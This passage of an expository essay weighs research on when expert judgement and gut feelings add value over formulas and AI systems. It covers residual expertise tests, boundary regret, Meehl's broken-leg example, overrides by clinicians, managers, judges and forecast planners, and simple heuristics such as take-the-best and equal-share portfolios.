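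This is strong evidence that the physicians' decisions contained information missing from the nine inputs, but much weaker evidence that the information came from intuition. Alur and colleagues mention that the score leaves out blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely and which a physician can ask about. A physician who admits someone for that reason can say so, and the hospital could add the use of these drugs to the score as a tenth input. Differences between the hospitals might also have contributed. If one hospital had sicker patients and admitted people more readily, decisions would be related to outcomes even if no physician could tell two similar patients apart.

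The physicians' advantage was measured against only nine inputs, so a model that used the whole medical record might remove some or all of it. The decisions may also have affected the outcomes. An admitted patient may have an urgent procedure that they would have done without at home, which would make admission look wiser than it was. But admission may save someone who would have died at home, which would make it look needless. A specialist usually decided on the procedure and the researchers could see which patients came back, which reduces the problem, but Alur and colleagues accept that their method does not deal with such effects.

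The test also needs many similar cases with known outcomes. A founder choosing a market has no counterpart who had identical inputs and chose differently, so the test can't show whether her feeling about that decision is informative. At most, researchers could apply it to judgements that she or people like her make repeatedly, such as which job applicants to hire.

### Cases that models cannot separate

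Identical cases quickly become rare as the number of inputs grows. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the bleeding patients and found that 2,893 of them already fell into 669 groups with identical inputs. Most groups contained only a handful of people, too few to learn which kinds of patient a physician should see.

Their solution is to choose a family of models and group patients so that, within each group, the predictions of every model in the family have almost no relation to the outcome. If the expert's judgements still predict the outcome within a group, they contain information that no model in the family captures. Here the family was simple decision trees, which sort patients using up to three questions in a row, such as whether the pulse is above some value. This gave seven groups.

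The physicians' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within these groups, but using them for every patient brought little benefit. In 724 patients whom the researchers had set aside, adding the decisions lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A policy of using physicians' judgment for only one of the seven groups, which automated 86% of all decisions, looked better. It would have admitted 54% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77% for the physicians. But it caught 97.4% of the patients with bad outcomes, below the 99% minimum in medical guidelines.

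Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, used the same approach on 500 chest X-rays. They compared three radiologists with eight machine-learning models at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth. On average the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But on 148 X-rays, nearly 30% of the total, all eight models predicted atelectasis. Among these patients, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those without the condition while still finding 84% of those with it.

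The radiologist was right about only one more patient than the models. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The radiologist therefore cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 ill ones, which makes 107 correct diagnoses, compared with 106 for the models. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The models' yes-or-no answers also leave out their confidence scores, so a stricter threshold for diagnosing a collapsed lung might have cleared some of the same patients.

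The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they cannot have had residual information in the strict sense. They read the image in a way that these eight models did not, though a newer model might. In a task from the same paper that comes closer to gut feeling, people looked at photographs of groups who had just tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number and ages of the people, was right 72% of the time, while the best group of human judges was right 67% of the time. People's guesses still helped to predict success among photographs that simple decision trees could not separate. Presumably they noticed something, perhaps in the faces, that was not among the 33 features.

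### Information that never changes a decision

A judgement can contain residual information and still not help the person who has to act. Decision theorists measure the *value of information* by how much it would improve results, on average, if used in the best possible way. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies this idea to people and AI systems by calculating how much one party's judgement could improve decisions that already use the other's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) stresses that the value of the two together matters more than the value of either alone, and that people may not achieve that combined value if they give the model's advice too much or too little weight.

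In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue that tests like those of Alur and colleagues measure the wrong thing for anyone deciding whether to pay for human review. Suppose that a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of an illness, and 30 of them have it. A doctor worries about 25 of the patients, of whom 15 are ill. Among the other 75, another 15 are ill. The doctor's worry is informative, because 60% of the patients who prompt it are ill, compared with 20% of the rest. The table shows the total loss under three policies, if an ordinary mistake counts as a loss of 1.

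| Cost of mistakes | Treat nobody | Treat the 25 | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds cost 1 | 30 | **25** | 70 |
| Missing an illness costs 5 | 150 | 85 | **70** |
| Treating a healthy patient costs 5 | **30** | 65 | 350 |

The doctor has the same knowledge in all three rows, but it improves the decision only in the first. There, both mistakes are equally bad, so the hospital should treat patients whose chance of illness is above 50%. The model alone would lead it to treat nobody, and listening to the doctor saves 5. In the second row, a missed illness is five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, which lowers the threshold to about 17%. Even the patients who do not worry the doctor are above that, so the hospital should treat everyone. In the last row the threshold is 83%, and even the patients who worry the doctor are below it, so the hospital should treat nobody.

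Shah and colleagues define *boundary regret* as the loss from sticking with the model's choice after learning the expert's judgement:

boundary regret = expected result of the best action − expected result of the model's action

Both expectations use the probability after the judgement is known. In the first row, the expected loss is 0.6 if a worrying patient is left untreated and 0.4 if the patient is treated, so the boundary regret is 0.2. It is zero for the other patients, so the average over all 100 is 0.05, which is the saving of 5 per 100 patients in the table. Shah and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the value of consulting an expert always equals the average boundary regret. The consultation has no value for a decision if none of the expert's possible judgements would move the probability across a line where the best action changes.

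They then paired one machine-learning model with each of five radiologists on each of five chest conditions, 25 combinations in all, and used the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth. For each combination, they calculated how much the radiologist's reading improved the probability for each X-ray, and whether that improvement was associated with boundary regret. They also examined the tenth of X-rays on which the radiologist and the model disagreed most.

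| Worse mistake | Act above | Correlation between better prediction and boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with no boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 0.48 | 11% |
| Missed disease, five times | 17% | −0.05 | 28% |
| False alarm, five times | 83% | −0.11 | 97% |

In the last row, 18 of the 25 combinations had no boundary regret, so the correlation depends on the other seven. A hospital in that position could gain almost nothing from asking its radiologists, even if they knew much more than the model.

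The difference matters when experts have little time. When a missed disease and a false alarm were counted as equally bad and there was time to review one X-ray in ten, choosing the X-rays with the highest expected boundary regret led to about nine more correct decisions per 100. Choosing those on which the radiologist was likely to be most informative led to fewer than five, hardly better than choosing at random. A much simpler method, reviewing the cases closest to the line between two actions, led to about seven. It did almost as well as boundary regret when a missed disease was counted as five times as bad as a false alarm.

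These gains are probably large partly because the model was weak. When radiologists reviewed half of the X-rays, the number of correct decisions rose by 33 per 100, so the model alone must have been wrong at least that often. A more accurate model would leave fewer mistakes to correct. Inaccurate probabilities can also distort estimates of boundary regret, because a small error near the boundary may make a useless opinion look valuable.

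The definition also assumes a fixed list of actions and agreement on how bad each outcome would be, and both are often open to question. A feeling too weak to change a decision today may change it tomorrow when combined with a blood test. A new option can also make the same feeling useful. A nurse who can only call a doctor or do nothing may not act on a mild worry about a child with a low score, but if she can also check the child again in fifteen minutes, the worry may be a good reason to do so.

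## When to override a formula in an exceptional case

Many decisions have no middle course, such as checking a child again later. A manager hires an applicant or doesn't, and a judge releases a defendant or detains him. A person who disagrees with the model must either follow it or *override* it by following their own judgement. Even strong defenders of formulas accept that some overrides are right, so the dispute is about how often people should make them.

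### The broken leg

Meehl's broken-leg example comes from his 1957 article *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A sociologist has an equation that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the sociologist learns from the professor's doctor that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible sociologist would abandon the equation's prediction, because the equation leaves out broken legs only because they are so rare that none appeared in the cases used to build and test it.

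Meehl contrasted the broken-leg case with that of a clinician who overrules a formula because he thinks a patient has an unresolved conflict about a mother figure, and that people with such conflicts do the opposite of what the formula predicts. The broken leg has four features that make overriding the formula safe, all of which the supposed conflict lacks.

| | Broken leg | Supposed mother problem |
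|---|---|---|
| Is it an objective fact? | Yes, anyone can check it | No, another clinician may not see it |
| How closely is it related to the outcome? | Almost perfectly, as everyone knows from experience | Nobody has measured it |
| Does its effect depend on other facts about the person? | No, it keeps young and old, shy and sociable at home | Very probably |
| Does the prediction need a doubtful theory? | No | Yes, a theory of unconscious conflict |

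Meehl's advice was to override the formula when the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

Real cases usually fall somewhere between the two. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse, refused to give intravenous fluids to a woman with a dialysis catheter. This was close to the broken-leg case, because anyone could see the catheter, and the danger of extra fluid to someone with failing kidneys is standard medical knowledge. But the effect of the fluids also depended on how badly she needed them for a possible infection, a complication the broken-leg case doesn't have.

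The broken-leg example gives little support for overriding a formula on a gut feeling. Anyone can state and check that a leg is broken, but a nurse who feels uneasy about a child and can't say why gives her colleagues nothing to check. Her feeling can justify overruling a score only if such feelings have proved right before.

Meehl proposed that clinicians record how confident they were each time they disagreed with the formula, so that researchers could later check whether the most confident overrides had succeeded. Without such a record, confidence gives little reason to override the formula, because people also feel sure when several pieces of evidence merely repeat the same information.

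### How often an override must be right

Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 75 of 100 cases, and an expert overrides it in 20 of the 100. Each correct override fixes one of the formula's mistakes, and each wrong override spoils a correct answer.

| Overrides that are right | Overrides that are wrong | Correct answers in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 65 |
| 10 | 10 | 75 |
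| 12 | 8 | 79 |
| 16 | 4 | 87 |

Suppose a formula is right in 75 of 100 cases and an expert overrides it in 20 of them. She has to be right in 10 of the 20 to match the formula's total. If she chose the 20 at random, she would be right in only about five, because the formula is wrong in a quarter of all cases, and the total would fall to about 65. To improve on the formula, she has to find a group of cases in which it is wrong more than half of the time.

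The more accurate a formula is, the harder it is to improve on its results by overriding it. If it is right in 95 of 100 cases, it makes only five mistakes. An expert who overrides 20 cases, including those five, corrects five mistakes but makes 15 new ones, leaving 85 cases right.

Meehl's records of confidence could help here. Suppose 10 of the expert's 20 overrides are right, so she adds nothing overall. If she felt very sure in eight of the 20 cases and was right in six of them, her employer could let her override only when she is that sure. The total would then rise to 79.

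The break-even point for an override, like the threshold for treating a patient, is lower when the mistake it may prevent is worse than the one it may cause. This is a good reason to let a nurse move a child up a band based on a feeling, but to require much stronger evidence before anyone moves a child down.

### Clinicians who disagree with an AI system

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned this arithmetic into a general condition. They consider a person who makes a judgement, sees an AI system's answer and then makes a final decision. If the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree, only disagreements can make a difference:

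accuracy of the final decision − accuracy of the AI = share of cases in which the person rightly overrides the AI − share in which the person wrongly overrides it

When the AI is more accurate than the person, the two together do better than either alone if and only if the person overrides the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Campagner and colleagues call this *human correction*.

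They then examined seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and decided again. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Right when overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
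| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

A joint gain appeared only in the last three studies, and in all of them the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. In the other four, the AI helped the clinicians, but they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In none of the seven did people improve on an AI that was more accurate than they were. The evidence is somewhat artificial, since five of the studies used a simulated AI. The two that used a real one, on spinal fractures and growths in the large bowel, both showed a joint gain.

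Campagner and colleagues' counts show that clinicians in the four studies without a gain lost accuracy mainly by holding on to wrong answers. They kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI. When they had been right and the AI wrong, they gave way at most about 15% of the time. This differs from the problem the researchers suspect, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

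### Managers who hire against a test

Outside such studies, people seldom write down their own judgement before they see the model's prediction. Economists have instead asked whether people who more often override the model get better results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied this question at 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

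The firms mainly wanted people who would stay, because they paid for several weeks of training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. The test helped, and workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one did. Among the 445 managers, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose time in the job was 6% to 7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something that the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

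One possible explanation is that the green applicants had turned the job down, which would look like an exception because the researchers could not see job offers. But they found the same pattern when they looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. They also followed applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds whom the manager had preferred, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than preferred reds. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than preferred yellows, but that difference could be due to chance. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays to get faster workers, but at the six firms that measured hourly output, there was no sign that exceptions had raised it.

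These results suggest that many managers made exceptions because they thought they knew a decisive fact when they did not. Some exceptions may still have been right, since even a manager with a poor record may sometimes know such a fact. The managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired.

### Judges who overrule a bail score

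Bail decisions are harder to study because a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to miss a court date or commit a new crime, so nobody can see directly whether the judge was right to detain him. A judge may also agree with a score about the risk but override it because she is more willing to release people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which describes a randomised trial of another bail score, reports that where judges' decisions differed from the score's recommendations, the recommendations tended to be harsher.

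Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around both problems. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city, where an algorithm recommended release or detention. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The analysis had three main steps:

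1. *Estimate the missing outcomes.* Which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on duty, so different judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release nearly everyone at a given level of risk. Their results, extended to the point at which everyone goes free, indicate how the detained defendants would have behaved.
2. *Match the release rate.* If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm also releases 80%, starting with those it scores as safest.
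3. *Compare misconduct.* A judge who is merely more lenient than the algorithm will now do as well as it does. She will do better only if she is better at telling who is dangerous.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

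The successful judges had no more experience than the others, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, they became less likely to release other defendants, but the successful judges did not.

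Angelova and colleagues also modeled each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The less successful judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had. The successful judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they had useful information beyond those facts.

About six judges are too few to show much about what makes a good judge. Their success is also weak evidence for trusting gut feelings about people, because judges in this court usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The successful judges probably added a better reading of facts on paper, such as a note about mental illness, and a better formula might use some of those facts too.

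Judges may also follow or ignore a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. She attributes this to a change in the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm may receive less blame.

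### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Manufacturers and retailers forecast demand for thousands of products, and their planners often change the computer's figures. A planner can change a forecast in the right direction and still make it worse by changing it too much. Suppose the computer forecasts sales of 600 and a planner raises this to 650. The change improves the forecast only if sales exceed 625. If sales are 610, the planner was right that the forecast was too low, but the change increased the error from 10 to 40.

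Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). Judgmental adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies, all manufacturers. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy, and lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising one. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reports how often planners at the three manufacturers moved a forecast in the right direction.

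| Change to the forecast | Right direction |
|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% |
| Large increase | 74% |
| Small cut | 63% |
| Large cut | 79% |

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, think that large changes to a forecast do better than small ones because they take some nerve. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to justify it, so she probably knows of a real event, such as a promotion, that the computer has not accounted for. Many small changes look like tinkering. One consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts for products that come up early, before they get tired. If the size of a change is a rough sign of confidence, the better results of large changes are some evidence that Meehl's idea of trusting only the most confident overrides could work.

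Increases probably do worse because planners are optimistic. They expect too much of promotions, and their colleagues in sales encourage them. At the manufacturers, cuts lowered the average error from 47% to 27% of actual sales, while increases raised it from 29% to 40%. Part of this contrast comes from the measure, because a forecast can be too high by several hundred percent but too low by at most 100%. The median error, which a few extreme cases hardly affect, fell after both kinds of change, from 21% to 16% for cuts and from 20% to 18% for increases.

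At the fourth company, a retailer, increasing the forecast doubled the average error. But Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent empty shelves, which is more than the most likely sales. Some overrides look like bad predictions because they estimate something other than likely sales.

Later studies with more data are less favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, and planners showed little sign of making good use of information the algorithm lacked. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* summarises an analysis of 30 million machine-learning forecasts at a European grocery chain, where planners' changes did not improve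 accuracy on average.

Two field experiments in spare-parts retailing measured profit rather than accuracy. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), managers could override the decisions of a data-driven tool, and their overrides significantly reduced profit. They did better than the tool only for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had only a short sales history for those products. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants could instead change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which then made the decision. Profit was 4.92% higher than with full automation.

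The experiments may differ in other ways, but the contrast fits Meehl's distinction between collecting facts and combining them. A merchant who knows that a garage chain is about to place a large order can add that to the forecast and still let the algorithm calculate how much stock to hold.

### Why people abandon formulas

People also override formulas because they have seen them make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose whether a statistical model or a person would make forecasts that their pay depended on. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. People lost confidence in a model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

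A formula's mistakes are a good reason to abandon it only if the alternative makes fewer. A formula that is right in 75 of 100 cases is wrong in one case in four, and an expert who watches it for a week may remember little besides those errors. But if she is right in 65 of 100 cases and decides every case herself, she will make ten more mistakes per 100 cases than the formula would.

Some people ignore a model's advice whether or not the model has just failed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another experiment, advice made people more accurate, but they still did much worse than the algorithm.

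Professional planners react to errors too. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and a field study of about 575,000 observations at a multinational retailer that was changing its forecasting system. Managers made larger adjustments to poor forecasts from an AI system than to poor forecasts from a traditional one.

A strong reaction to a run of errors can be right, because the errors may be the first sign that the market has changed. But such a change would be a reason to check or rebuild the model for every product. A planner can't tell from the errors which of tomorrow's forecasts is wrong, or by how much.

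Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A company might therefore tolerate small adjustments by its planners. These can do only limited damage, and a planner who can change a forecast by 2% might be less likely to discard it.

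## Simple rules when data are scarce or the world is changing

When a market changes, a company's forecasts may be wrong for months before it has enough new data to rebuild its model. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that people have good tools for such times. They think many gut feelings are *heuristics*, simple rules that ignore some of the available information and that people often apply unconsciously. In Gigerenzer's example, outfielders run so that the angle of their gaze to the ball stays constant, which lets them ignore the wind and the ball's spin.

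They also claim that heuristics can predict more accurately than complex models, even when information and computing time are free. Most of their evidence is for this claim, and it comes largely from rules that researchers ran on computers.

### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the success of simple rules with a standard result in statistics. A model's average squared error has three parts:

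prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. *Variance* measures how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. *Noise* is variation that no model could predict.

Suppose a new café sells 12 cakes on an average sunny day and 10 on an average rainy one, with a standard deviation of 4 in both cases. The owner doesn't know these figures. She can predict sales from a separate average for each kind of weather, or ignore the weather and use one average for all days.

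| Days seen of each kind | Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Separate averages | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 | One average | 1 | 4 | 16 | **21** |
| 8 | Separate averages | 0 | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 8 | One average | 1 | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| 20 | Separate averages | 0 | 0.8 | 16 | **16.8** |
| 20 | One average | 1 | 0.4 | 16 | 17.4 |

The single average tends towards 11, so it is always one cake off, but it uses twice as many days as each separate average and so varies half as much. Until the owner has seen eight days of each kind, she does better by ignoring the weather, even though it affects sales.

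Gigerenzer and Brighton make the same point with temperatures. They invented a place whose temperature over the year follows a fairly simple degree-3 polynomial, and fitted other polynomials to samples of 30 noisy observations. A degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true shape. The degree-10 curve had fitted the noise, a mistake that statisticians call *overfitting*.

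This explains why simple rules do well when data are scarce. It doesn't cover a changing world, because the formula assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

### Take-the-best and recognition

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a rule called *take-the-best* for judging which of two things ranks higher on some measure. One of its first tests was to say which of two cities has more inhabitants, using yes-or-no cues such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. It works as follows:

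1. *Recognition.* If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose that one.
2. *Search.* If you know both, go through the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city when it distinguishes between the two.
3. *Stop.* Stop at the first cue on which one city has a "yes" and the other a "no".
4. *Decide.* Choose the city with the "yes".

Suppose the best cue is being the national capital and the next best is having a top-league team. If neither city is the capital and only one has a team, take-the-best picks that city, even if every remaining cue favours the other.

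The first step also works alone, as the *recognition heuristic*. It is probably the closest of these rules to a gut feeling, since it needs only a sense of having heard a name before. People recognise big cities more often than small ones, so familiarity is a clue to a city's size, although a small town may be famous for a disaster.

Knowing less can even improve accuracy. Suppose that when people recognise only one of two cities, it is the larger one 80% of the time, and that when they recognise both, they can use what they know to pick the larger one 60% of the time. Someone who has heard of half of 100 cities can use recognition in about half of all pairs, has to guess in a quarter, and uses knowledge in the other quarter, getting about 68% right overall. Someone who has heard of every city has only knowledge to go on and gets 60%. The advantage disappears if knowledge is at least as reliable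 as recognition. In a test on the 2005 Wimbledon men's matches, picking the player whose name more people recognised was right about 70% of the time, the same as the official seedings.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also describe a comparison of methods on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago schools has the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression fitted the known cases best but did worse on new cases than both take-the-best and a simple count of the favourable cues, which works like the equal weights that Dawes tested. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per question, while the other two used 7.7. In later tests it also beat a simple neural network and several other machine-learning methods of the time.

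Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an artificial environment in which take-the-best has no bias, but it still did worse there than a more thorough version that accounts for how the cues overlap.

### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of choosing investments that gives the highest expected return for a given amount of risk, but he split his own retirement savings 50-50. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes Gigerenzer calling this choice a "hunch". However, Markowitz could explain that he wanted to avoid feeling stupid whichever way the stock market went, so he was using a conscious rule of thumb. The rule is known as 1/N because each of N investments gets an equal share.

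DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N, which divides money equally among N investments, with 14 optimising models on seven sets of data and found that none of the models was consistently better. Optimisation requires estimates of every investment's expected return and of how the returns move together, and the errors in these estimates outweighed the gains from optimising. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 investments, and about 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50.

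Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. The table shows some of the Sharpe ratios they found. A Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of that excess return, so higher is better.

| Investments | Equal shares | Optimised, in hindsight | Optimised, on new data |
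|---|---|---|---|
| US industries | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Stock markets of eight countries and a world index | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 24 US portfolios, mostly grouped by company size and value | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Most of the optimiser's apparent success with the industries was overfitting. In the last row, it lost much less and easily beat equal shares (1/N). No model beat 1/N on every dataset, but more models beat it on some datasets than in the original study.

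*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes the 2009 study's result to its inputs. The study assumed that each investment would go on earning what it had earned over the previous five or ten years. Collins explains that in February 2009 this would have meant expecting shares to lose 5.66% a year and bonds to earn about 3%, so nobody would have held shares. With longer records, or even rough but plausible assumptions, the optimised portfolios won.

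If Kritzman and colleagues are right, a person can help by supplying a sensible expectation and leaving the weighing to the formula. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) likewise finds that optimisation benefits investors with modest forecasting ability, though whether many investors have it is a separate question. Collins also cites research suggesting that much of the published success of optimisation comes from researchers trying many methods and reporting those that worked. The dispute is unresolved, and 1/N is better described as hard to beat than as superior.

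### Last week's flu count

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its engineers chose 45 search variables from 50 million queries. The model missed the start of the 2009 swine flu outbreak, so the engineers expanded it to about 160 variables. It then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and Google closed it in 2015.

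*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's model with a *recency heuristic*, which predicts that this week's share will equal last week's official figure. Between 2007 and 2015, the heuristic was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google's model by 0.38. These errors were calculated using official reports that included later corrections. With the reports as first published, the only ones available at the time, the average errors were 0.27 for the heuristic, 0.42 for Google's model, and 0.24 for a regression on last week's figure.

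Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the heuristic of using last week's figure as the forecast won because it adapts quickly, and that its simplicity was incidental. When flu suddenly jumps to a new level, the heuristic is wrong only once, because the next forecast includes the jump. A model fitted to earlier winters repeats its error until somebody updates it. But some very simple rules, such as always predicting the long-run average, do not adapt at all. Last week's figure is also always too low while an epidemic is growing exponentially.

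Castle's explanation seems right, and it explains what bias and variance don't. A complex model can adapt too. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) combined past flu figures with search data and re-estimated the weights every week from the previous two years. Their model's average error was 35% smaller than the recency heuristic's, whereas the average error of Google's model was 83% larger than the heuristic's.

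Google's model had therefore been less accurate than the heuristic, even though its data could have improved on the heuristic's predictions. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found the same when they corrected the model's estimates with figures from the previous three weeks, which reduced its squared error by 44%. The searches still contained information about flu, just as a less accurate expert's judgement may still contain useful information.

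### Managers' rule for lost customers

Some tests involve rules that experienced people use in practice. To decide which past customers were still active, managers at an airline and a clothing company told researchers, they assumed that anyone who had bought nothing for nine months was probably gone. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report how this *hiatus heuristic* compared with a standard statistical model of repeat purchases.

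| Company | Errors, managers' rule | Errors, statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 23% | 27% |
| Clothing company | 17% | 25% |

At an online CD retailer, the two did equally well. These results support the value of the managers' experience, because the managers supplied the nine-month figure. But the managers could state the rule, and the researchers applied it to every customer. Nobody tested whether the managers' feelings about individual customers would have done as well.

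### From deep uncertainty to gut feelings

The case for trusting gut feelings under deep uncertainty combines these results with a claim about people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows the probabilities, so nobody can calculate the best choice.
2. A complex model has to estimate many quantities from past cases, which are few or come from a world that has since changed.
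3. The errors in those estimates often cost more than a simple rule loses by ignoring information.
4. A simple rule that suits the situation will therefore often do better.
5. Experienced people have learned such rules, and many of their gut feelings come from applying them.
6. So people should give weight to their gut feelings in these situations.

The first premise follows from the definition of deep uncertainty, and the flu and portfolio studies give some support to the next three. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) also cites a proof that supports equal shares. If investors want to do as well as possible in the worst case, their best portfolio comes closer to equal shares the less they trust their estimated probabilities. But dividing money equally requires a list of the options, which a founder in a new market may be unable to make.

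The fifth premise is the weakest because stable cues and accurate feedback are scarce under deep uncertainty. Change can also make an expert's rule as outdated as the statistical model.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, accept the first premise in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) but draw a different conclusion. They think putting probabilities on a unique situation often only disguises ignorance. They advise decision-makers to ask "What is going on here?" instead, form the best explanation they can, invite others to challenge it, and choose a plan that will hold up even if the explanation is wrong. A model can help clarify one part of that explanation.

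This is sensible advice for a founder whose market has no history, but it gives little support to gut feelings. Colleagues can challenge an explanation only if it is put into words, so an unexplained feeling is at most a reason to look for an explanation. Their approach is also hard to test, because it produces a story and a plan, while a heuristic produces a prediction that researchers can score.

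### A winning rule is still a formula

Take-the-best, 1/N and the nine-month rule are all formal models. When such a rule beats a regression, one formula has beaten another.

*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online essay, asks how formulas can outperform clinicians if simple heuristics make people smart. The two findings are compatible, and both favour simple formulas. In the studies of heuristics, a computer applied the rules perfectly, whereas the clinicians combined cues in their heads and did so inconsistently.

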